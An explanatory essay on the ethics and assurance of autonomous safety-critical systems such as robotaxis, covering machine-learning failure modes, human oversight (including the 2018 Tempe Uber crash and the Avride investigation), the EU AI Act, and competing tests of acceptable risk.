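# The ethics of autonomous systems in safety-critical use and the case for assurance beyond machine learning

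## Autonomy, machine learning and assurance explained

An autonomous system makes decisions with some degree of independence from human control. The most familiar examples are cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs these robotaxis in 15 American cities and completes more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The cars are also safety-critical, the engineering term for any system or function whose failure can kill or injure people. Much of their behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a program learns how to behave from data rather than from instructions written by engineers. Safety engineers, philosophers and regulators disagree about what a developer must be able to show before putting such a machine among people.

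A single trip can illustrate most of the terms. In November 2026, Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to riders in Torrance and added Universal Studios as a destination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Suppose a passenger books a ride from Torrance to Universal Studios.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes autonomy as a spectrum. At the lower end are advisory systems, such as a phone app that suggests a route, where the machine does some or most of the deciding and a person follows or ignores its recommendation. At the upper end, people hand over both the decision and the action, as a passenger in a self-driving car does after choosing the destination. The car industry divides the range between them into numbered levels defined by SAE, an engineering society. At Levels 1 and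 2, the driver's hands stay on the wheel. At Level 3, the car drives itself on certain roads, but a person must be ready to take back control. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car has its own fallback and needs no driver within its permitted area. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) suspect that the middle levels may be more dangerous than the top ones, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and take over from it.

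Some philosophers object to the word "decide" here. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on military uses, denies that machines decide or choose anything. The objection does not apply to the less demanding engineering sense of the word, in which a decision is a computation that selects one course of action out of several.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

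McDermid and colleagues model an autonomous system as a loop of four steps. The loop applies, for example, when the car nears a junction in Torrance and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras detect the colour of traffic lights and the wording of signs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene, while radar measures speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

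The next step is understanding, in which software computes properties that no instrument measures. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which measures air pressure. A calculation that corrects for temperature and weather then converts the pressure into altitude. In the car, a similar but far harder calculation identifies a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser returns as a person walking towards the road. The measured and computed properties together form the world model, the car's internal representation of the street. If the pedestrian is missing from this model, the later steps will proceed as though the road were clear.

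In the third step, the software predicts where the pedestrian and the other traffic will go and selects a trajectory, meaning a path and speed for the next few seconds. The brakes, motor and steering then carry it out. As the car slows, the pedestrian may notice and cross, so the car's actions affect what its sensors detect next.

Machine learning is usually used in the two middle steps, understanding and deciding. Burton and colleagues credit recent advances in machine learning with making these steps feasible on unrestricted roads, while the brakes and steering remain largely conventional engineering. Waymo's car fits this pattern. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned model that merges the sensor data into objects and another that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A learned decoder then predicts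 what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate layer of onboard software checks.

### Training and generalisation

Each of those models is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers set by training it on data. In outline, engineers train a pedestrian detector on many street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. They feed an image to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, and the network outputs a guess. An algorithm measures how far the guess is from the marking and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, most of the guesses are right. Driving behaviour can also come from trial and error. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where the program receives rewards or penalties for its actions and training makes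 the rewarded ones more likely.

Engineers never write down what a pedestrian looks like. They choose the data, the design of the network and the measure of error, and the resulting rule is whatever the network's numbers jointly compute. Waymo counts this as a strength, since the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Burton and colleagues agree that learning suits tasks nobody can spell out as if-then instructions. But they say that developers who could not specify the behaviour in advance must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what was wanted, which may be no easier than specifying it.

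The pedestrian in Torrance does not appear in the training images, so the developer relies on generalisation, which means correct output for inputs that were not in the training data. The developer estimates this by testing the network on images kept out of training. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example of how generalisation can fail. If too few people in the training images wear yellow, the network may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Testing on images from the same collection could easily miss this, because those images would contain just as few people in yellow.

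### A driverless train and a driverless car

London's Docklands Light Railway has run trains under computer control since 1987, so by the definition above it is an autonomous system too. McDermid and colleagues contrast it with cars. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, a signalling system controls how trains move, and railways of this kind have good safety records. Engineers can list in advance nearly every situation such a train will meet and specify a response to each.

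This arrangement depends on the track staying closed. *Derailment near Deptford Bridge station* (2009), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the day's first train from Lewisham on 4 April 2008, running in automatic mode with 59 people on board, hit a steel drilling jig that engineering workers had been using on the line earlier that morning. One axle derailed and the train stopped 88 metres further on, with nobody hurt. Driverless trains can still have staff on board. In RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station*, a door trapped a passenger's coat, and the trapped part was too small for the door's sensor to detect. A member of staff on the train was responsible for dispatching it, but he could not see the door because of defects in the CCTV.

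A street has no barrier, and Burton and colleagues consider a complete specification of city traffic impossible because it is so varied and because people will change how they behave once driverless cars are common. The setting therefore matters as much as the machine. The Docklands line's control computer would be useless on the streets of Torrance, and most of Waymo's learned perception would be of little use on the railway.

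Robotaxi developers try to recover some of the railway's advantage by restricting where and when the cars run, typically to mapped city areas for which they hold test data. These restrictions define an operating domain, which is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) for which engineers have designed a system to work safely. The operating domain can differ from the area where a company offers rides. Waymo's riders still cannot go to Los Angeles International Airport, but the company is in talks with airport officials, which suggests that the obstacle is permission more than engineering. Koopman and Widen add a difficulty that older machines did not have. A pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of weather it cannot handle, but a robotaxi caught in a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast has to detect for itself that it has left its operating domain, and then do something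 reasonably safe.

### Hazard, risk, fault, error, failure

Safety engineers use precise terms for how things go wrong, but the definitions vary between standards. Koopman and Widen quote ISO 26262, the main international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A count of crashes is therefore a poor measure of risk, because it ignores severity. The Los Angeles Times found that about 80% of the Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County this year caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

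A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a person in the road who is missing from the vehicle's world model. ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly, as sources of harm that arise from malfunction. Koopman and Widen think this leaves out too much. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. In many of these cases, a car had stopped, as designed, because its software could not handle the situation safely. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but delaying an ambulance is dangerous even if the car has not malfunctioned.

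*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard account of how a defect leads to an accident. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, as when the car does not yield to the pedestrian. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, such as a world model with a road sign where the pedestrian is standing. A fault is the cause of an error, such as the shortage of yellow clothing in the training images.

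Many errors never become failures. Burton and colleagues describe a network that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next, it rates the object 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign, although a person can hardly tell the frames apart. Software that considers several frames together might keep this error from affecting the brakes.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reverses the first two terms, following an international vocabulary in which an error, often a human mistake, comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the software. That order suits a learned component less well than hand-written code, since perhaps nobody made an identifiable mistake and there is no bad line to find. The older order also has trouble with learned components, and McDermid and colleagues think the whole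 scheme needs reconsidering for machine learning. Avižienis and colleagues do allow for a system that meets its specification but fails because the specification was inadequate. Burton and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what is specified.

### What assurance claims

Assurance means justifying, with argument and evidence, a claim that a system will cause harm no more often than a stated rate. For the ride from Torrance, the claim might be that cars of this type, on these streets and in this weather, seriously injure someone no more than once in a given number of miles. Developers often present the justification in a safety case, a structured argument with the evidence attached.

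*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance more loosely, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks. This leaves open how much confidence is sufficient, whereas outsiders can check a stated bound, even though it may turn out to be wrong. Under both definitions, the claim covers a particular use in a particular setting, and Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy* that it is never settled permanently. If Waymo retrains the software or moves the car to a snowier city, somebody has to revisit the argument.

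The same vocabulary applies well beyond cars. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven case studies, many of them research projects rather than products in service. In one from aviation, a drone uses cameras and thermal sensing to search the wall of a building for a fire, then flies close and sprays it. A medical case study covers DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments in York and Scarborough. It takes in vital signs and symptoms and suggests diagnoses and tests to a clinician, who makes the final judgement. DAISY works from rules that clinicians specified, which shows that a system can have some autonomy with little or no machine learning.

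The military example is a French Army challenge in which operators in a vehicle direct robots across contested ground. What a robot should do by itself after losing contact with its operators is still an open question in that challenge. Losing contact with a weapon is more serious because, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out, there may be nobody who can stop a mistaken attack once the system is out of range.

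### The thesis

A learned component needs complementary assurance, as well as good training and test results, before it is deployed in a safety-critical role. Complementary assurance means methods other than further training that limit, check or justify what the component does. The main ones are monitors, proofs, redundancy and explicit safety arguments. The opposing position, reliance on learning alone, is that good training and test results are enough.

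Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on dependable systems, make the most direct case for assurance beyond machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is infeasible for machine learning. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they conclude that engineers should treat the learned parts of a car as untrusted black boxes and have something else check them while the car is running.

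Waymo partly agrees. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to think so, because some competitors rely on a single learned system to turn camera input into steering. Waymo's own checking layer also uses AI, so its assurance partly relies on one learned component checking another. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such an arrangement if the checker differs enough from what it checks. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and people who think a good record is enough will question what further argument could add.

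The word "complementary" has another use in this literature. McDermid and colleagues start from established safety engineering and complement it with new methods for autonomy and learning. In the thesis, the starting point is machine learning, and the complement is whatever comes from outside it. A method can fit one sense and not the other. Duplicating a critical part so that no single breakdown causes an accident is decades-old practice in safety engineering, so it is not complementary in the first sense, but it does complement a learned component. McDermid and colleagues include testing a trained network on fresh data among their additions to safety engineering, but under the thesis this is still test performance, and more of it would not count as complementary assurance.

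## What adequate human oversight requires

Human oversight means supervision by a person who can understand what the system is doing and stop or correct it in time. It is the most familiar complement to a learned component. Lawmakers often ask for it, and developers of self-driving cars put a person in the driver's seat during testing. Many people assigned to oversee a machine cannot do so adequately, usually for predictable reasons.

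Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and name four things a person needs to do it. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to notice a risk and to tell which action would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, which someone drowsy or very bored lacks. The fourth is fitting intentions, because a capable overseer who does not care about the risk will not reduce it.

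Some of these conditions combine several requirements, and an operator may meet one but not another. She may see the road clearly but not understand that the car will leave emergency braking to her. She may have a working stop button but an employer who punishes stops. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that erodes knowledge and causal power, but it is worth considering separately for vehicles because anyone can calculate the time available. Adequate oversight therefore needs a person who can see what matters, understands it, has the time, authority and means to act, and is fit and motivated to do so.

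Sterz and colleagues also warn about pseudo-options, which look like control but change nothing. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), drone overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Motivation depends partly on the job itself, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

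Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power a supervisor needs, because contexts differ. That is reasonable in a definition, but assurance requires a number, because a claim about harm depends on how often the supervisor catches the machine's mistakes. She may meet every condition on most shifts and fail to do so on one.

### Approving, supervising and being absent

A person may approve each action before it takes effect, as a clinician does when she decides which of DAISY's suggested diagnoses to accept. A person may instead supervise, letting the system act and intervening when it goes wrong, as a safety operator does in a test car. Or the person may be absent, as in a robotaxi carrying only a passenger. Engineers often call these arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

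Human approval fails mostly because people defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high computed risk of reoffending and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. One remedy is to show the output only after the person has reached their own view. Requiring a written report to justify every override can make the problem worse, because the person may let a doubtful output stand.

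People who supervise automated systems are prone to inattention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and monitor the automated ones. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators also lose manual skills through disuse, although they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong.

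Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to something else while a system performs reliably. If nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit that psychologists call learned carelessness. Reminders to concentrate do little to change the habit, because each lapse without consequences reinforces it.

Even a willing driver may have too little time. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 180 metres ahead and prompts the driver to take over. If she needs five seconds to regain awareness of the road, the car covers 150 metres before she acts. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would need another 64 metres to stop, but only 30 remain. It hits the lorry at about 22 metres a second, or 79 km/h. The car could avoid this by braking during those five seconds, but then the driver is no longer providing the emergency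 protection. A handover suits events that the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of a mapped area.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 39 miles an hour, with Uber's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

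| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
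| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors worked and tracked her until the impact. But whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

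The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second pause in braking, during which the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The car did not alert the operator, Vasquez, when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

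The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, specified which system took priority and left Volvo's automatic braking on while its own software was driving.

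These choices made Vasquez the main protection in an emergency, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the programme played, according to Fox News.

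The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, probably enough to avoid or soften the collision. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. But an alert triggered when the software recognized the emergency could not have given her that long, so only continuous watching would have helped.

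Before the crash, the Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so human supervision tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though its checks over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

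The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Houck in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

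The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The description fits the Tempe crash only partly. Vasquez had time to act and chose to watch a programme at work. But Uber designed a job in which lapses were likely and then removed the other protections against them. How to divide the blame is part of the general question of responsibility for harm.

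### Sixteen crashes with a monitor aboard

Eight years later, supervised cars were still crashing. On 6 May 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects in the road. The 16 crashes, in Dallas and Austin, caused property damage and one minor injury. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that all of them happened under human supervision and that the records of only one mention a monitor trying to intervene.

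According to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, Avride replied that a trained operator was on board every time, that speeds were mostly low and that other road users had set off many of the events. An operator may have no time to respond when another driver turns into the car. The list also leaves out crashes that operators prevented, so we cannot tell from it what share of the software's mistakes they caught. But trained operators did fail to prevent some fairly ordinary errors, such as hitting stationary objects.

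In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, lists 21 incidents rather than 16 and traces the defect to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the software could make "with high confidence". When software makes a mistake with high confidence, it gives a supervisor no sign that she should take over.

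Owners of ordinary cars face the same problem. In 2026 the NTSB reported on crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which Fords with partial automation hit other vehicles, killing three people. In both crashes, the data showed that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The board identified alcohol as one of the safety issues, so automation may not have been the only reason the drivers failed to react.

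### Meaningful human control

Control may have to mean something other than having a person present, if that guarantees so little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take the term "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted to keep such control over the use of force but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

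Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell out the factual side with conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a commander wants to spare children, for example, the weapon system must detect children when they are at the target and must not report them when they are absent, and its behaviour must change accordingly. Good results are not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

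Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame her for its effects. A responsibility gap can open if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

The Tempe crash is a useful test of both conditions. The car did not track the most important reason, which was to avoid hitting people. That reason applies wherever people cross, but the software's predictions depended on crosswalks and on whether an object's label had just changed. The braking pause arguably did track a human reason, Uber's wish to avoid violent braking at false alarms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track its designers' reasons instead of its operator's, and even to serve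 bad goals. Whether the car met the tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons count as relevant, which their definition leaves to further moral argument.

Whether the system meets the tracing condition depends on how the condition is worded. Vasquez had training in the system's limits and knew that intervening was her job. Uber had designed the pause and relied on her to cover it, but did not adequately recognise how complacent operators become. Perhaps nobody understood how the car and its operator would perform together. The system probably fails if the condition requires actual understanding, but it passes if being in a position to understand is enough, since Uber had the camera footage and the list of rule-breakers. The looser reading helps identify who should answer for a crash, but meeting the condition in that sense did nothing to prevent this one.

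On this account, a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel could be under meaningful human control, while having a supervisor in a test car may not be enough to provide it. Changing the surroundings may also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot cope with pedestrians and cyclists, similar to the Docklands railway's use of barriers.

### Loosening review in stages

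Utah is reducing physician oversight of an AI prescriber in stages. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), by Becker's Hospital Review. Physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, they review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake could do at any stage.

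The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can block a bad prescription. But it provides only modest evidence of the AI's accuracy. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may also defer to it, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

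In the second stage, the patient may already be using the medicine. If reviewers found no errors across all 500 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%, assuming they missed nothing and later patients resemble earlier ones. Later review counts as oversight only if the correction comes in time. That is plausible for an acne cream but impossible when a car is about to hit someone.

Weekly samples can reveal a general decline, for instance after a software update, but they will probably miss a rare and dangerous error. At that stage physicians are checking the AI's overall performance and no longer protecting each patient. None of the stages would reveal a condition that the AI mistook for acne if the physician saw only the information the AI had relied on.

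### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar control. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

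Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of the conditions for adequate oversight. Sterz and colleagues read its demand for effectiveness as a minimum threshold for oversight measures. However, the article does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and knowing about automation bias does not free an overseer from it.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

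Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to several of the machines whose failures are most likely to kill. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws and tells the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when adding rules on AI under those laws. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Would it be safer to remove the person?

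Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He thinks the requirement can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts accountability onto the person overseeing it. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on that oversight.

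His subject is government decisions, but the argument also applies to Tempe, where Uber relied on an operator to compensate for known weaknesses in its software. Sterz and colleagues, however, call the evidence on oversight in general mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They also describe a design in which the machine acts alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise gives a person a short list of answers. On some tasks, people restricted to such a list have made more accurate decisions.

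A more radical reply is to remove the human supervisor, but neither the Tempe crash nor Waymo's record shows that this would be safer. People do sometimes override a machine that was right, and having a nominal supervisor can tempt a developer to leave out automatic protection. Tempe supports removal to some extent, since the simulations indicate that Volvo's brakes would probably have done better than Vasquez did. But that is a reason to have an automatic override running, and it could have run with her in the seat. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes comes from a comparison with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision.

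Removing the supervisor is safer when the machine has its own dependable fallback and the supervisor's interventions do more harm than good, or when relying on the supervisor has displaced a better safeguard. A developer can investigate this before deployment by inserting faults in a simulator and measuring how many the supervisors catch, how quickly they respond and how often they intervene wrongly. The developer can also observe real shifts, as Uber could have done by using its own cameras to check how often its operators were looking at the road.

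## When it is permissible to expose people to a machine's risks

A robotaxi's passengers have at least chosen to get in, but the car could also kill pedestrians and cyclists who made no such choice. A company may impose that risk only if the risk is acceptable and the company has good grounds for believing that it is.

A machine's risk may be acceptable even if nobody has good grounds for believing it is, as when a careless company releases a car that happens to be safe. A careful company may also have thorough evidence that its car is safe and still be wrong, because the software has a flaw that no reasonable effort would have found. Public argument about how safe is safe enough is mostly about whether the risk is acceptable, while assurance is mostly about the grounds for believing that it is.

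### Tests of acceptable risk

Engineering standards do not settle which risks are acceptable. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". An engineer who follows the standard still has to find out what those concepts allow. Three tests for acceptable risk are in common use.

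British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the added safety. Regulators usually also set a limit above which they will not normally tolerate a risk.

A French principle, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), requires a new system to be generally at least as good as the existing one. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider it a possible basis for judging automated driving where data on the existing system are available.

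*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) defines positive risk balance as a self-driving car being safer than a human driver, and notes that people usually measure it by deaths. The idea is closely associated with *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a German government commission. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission found automated driving to be an ethical imperative, not just permissible, if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

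These tests can give different results. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over a given distance, and the robotaxis already working in a city kill 50 over the same distance. A second company wants to introduce a car that would kill 80. An extra radar costing a few hundred dollars would cut this to 70, but the company leaves it out. The car has a positive risk balance, because 80 is less than 100. It fails the ALARP test, because the radar is cheap for the number of deaths it would prevent. It also fails the French test if the existing system is taken to be the robotaxis rather than the human drivers.

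If the company fits the radar and no other cheap improvement is available, the car passes the ALARP test but is still worse than its competitor. Even a car that kills 120 people could pass if nobody knew a practicable way to improve it and the regulator's ceiling was high enough. Positive risk balance would rule that car out, so it is useful as a minimum, but meeting it does not justify omitting the radar.

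Positive risk balance also depends on which human drivers provide the comparison, and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, stress how hard it is to construct a like-for-like baseline. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. If drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and account for 30% of the deaths, sober drivers kill about 71 people over the distance in which drivers as a whole kill 100. An automated car that kills 80 over that distance is safer than the average driver but about 12% more dangerous than a sober one. Sometimes the right comparison is with mass transit, which is far safer than driving, so a robotaxi that draws passengers off buses can add to road deaths even if it drives better than a person.

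### Who dies when 4,000 deaths become 3,200

Suppose driving kills 40,000 people a year, roughly the American toll, and machines take over a tenth of the driving at 20% lower risk. Annual deaths from that tenth would fall from 4,000 to 3,200.

Some of the 3,200 might have lived if people had been driving. The machines never drink or fall asleep, so they might prevent 2,000 of the original deaths. But they might also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as failing to recognise a construction worker in yellow, and kill 1,200 people who would have been safe with a human driver. The total would still be 3,200. The people saved will not know that a machine saved them, but the families of the 1,200 may find out that a human driver would have braked.

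A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, will say that the change is permissible and probably obligatory, because refusing it means 800 more deaths a year. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains why expected deaths are a fairly safe guide in such cases. Road accidents are so numerous that random variation evens out. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected annual toll in a region from 400 to 300, about 100 more people a year will actually survive.

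Hansson objects to relying on this calculation alone, because it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so by this calculation the manager should send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

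With the cars, unlike the gas leak, nobody faces anything like a 90% chance of death, and nobody can name the 1,200 in advance. If the improvement is spread evenly, every person's chance of dying falls, so each of the 1,200 had a reason beforehand to welcome the machines. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it fails if the average risk falls while some people's risk rises.

A separate difficulty, which Hansson takes from Robert Nozick, is whether a person's right not to be killed includes a right not to be exposed to even a small chance of being killed. If it did, all driving would be forbidden. One could instead say that the right lapses below some probability, but theories of rights give no principled way to choose that probability. Under these theories, stealing even a pin usually violates a right.

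### Consent and fair exchange

It isn't possible to get everyone's permission, though that would solve the problem. Hansson points out that if actual consent were required, each resident could veto every driver in town, and the drivers could veto her coal fire. Philosophers in the social contract tradition ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But people would still disagree, because cautious people would try to avoid the worst outcome while others would accept some danger for a better average outcome.

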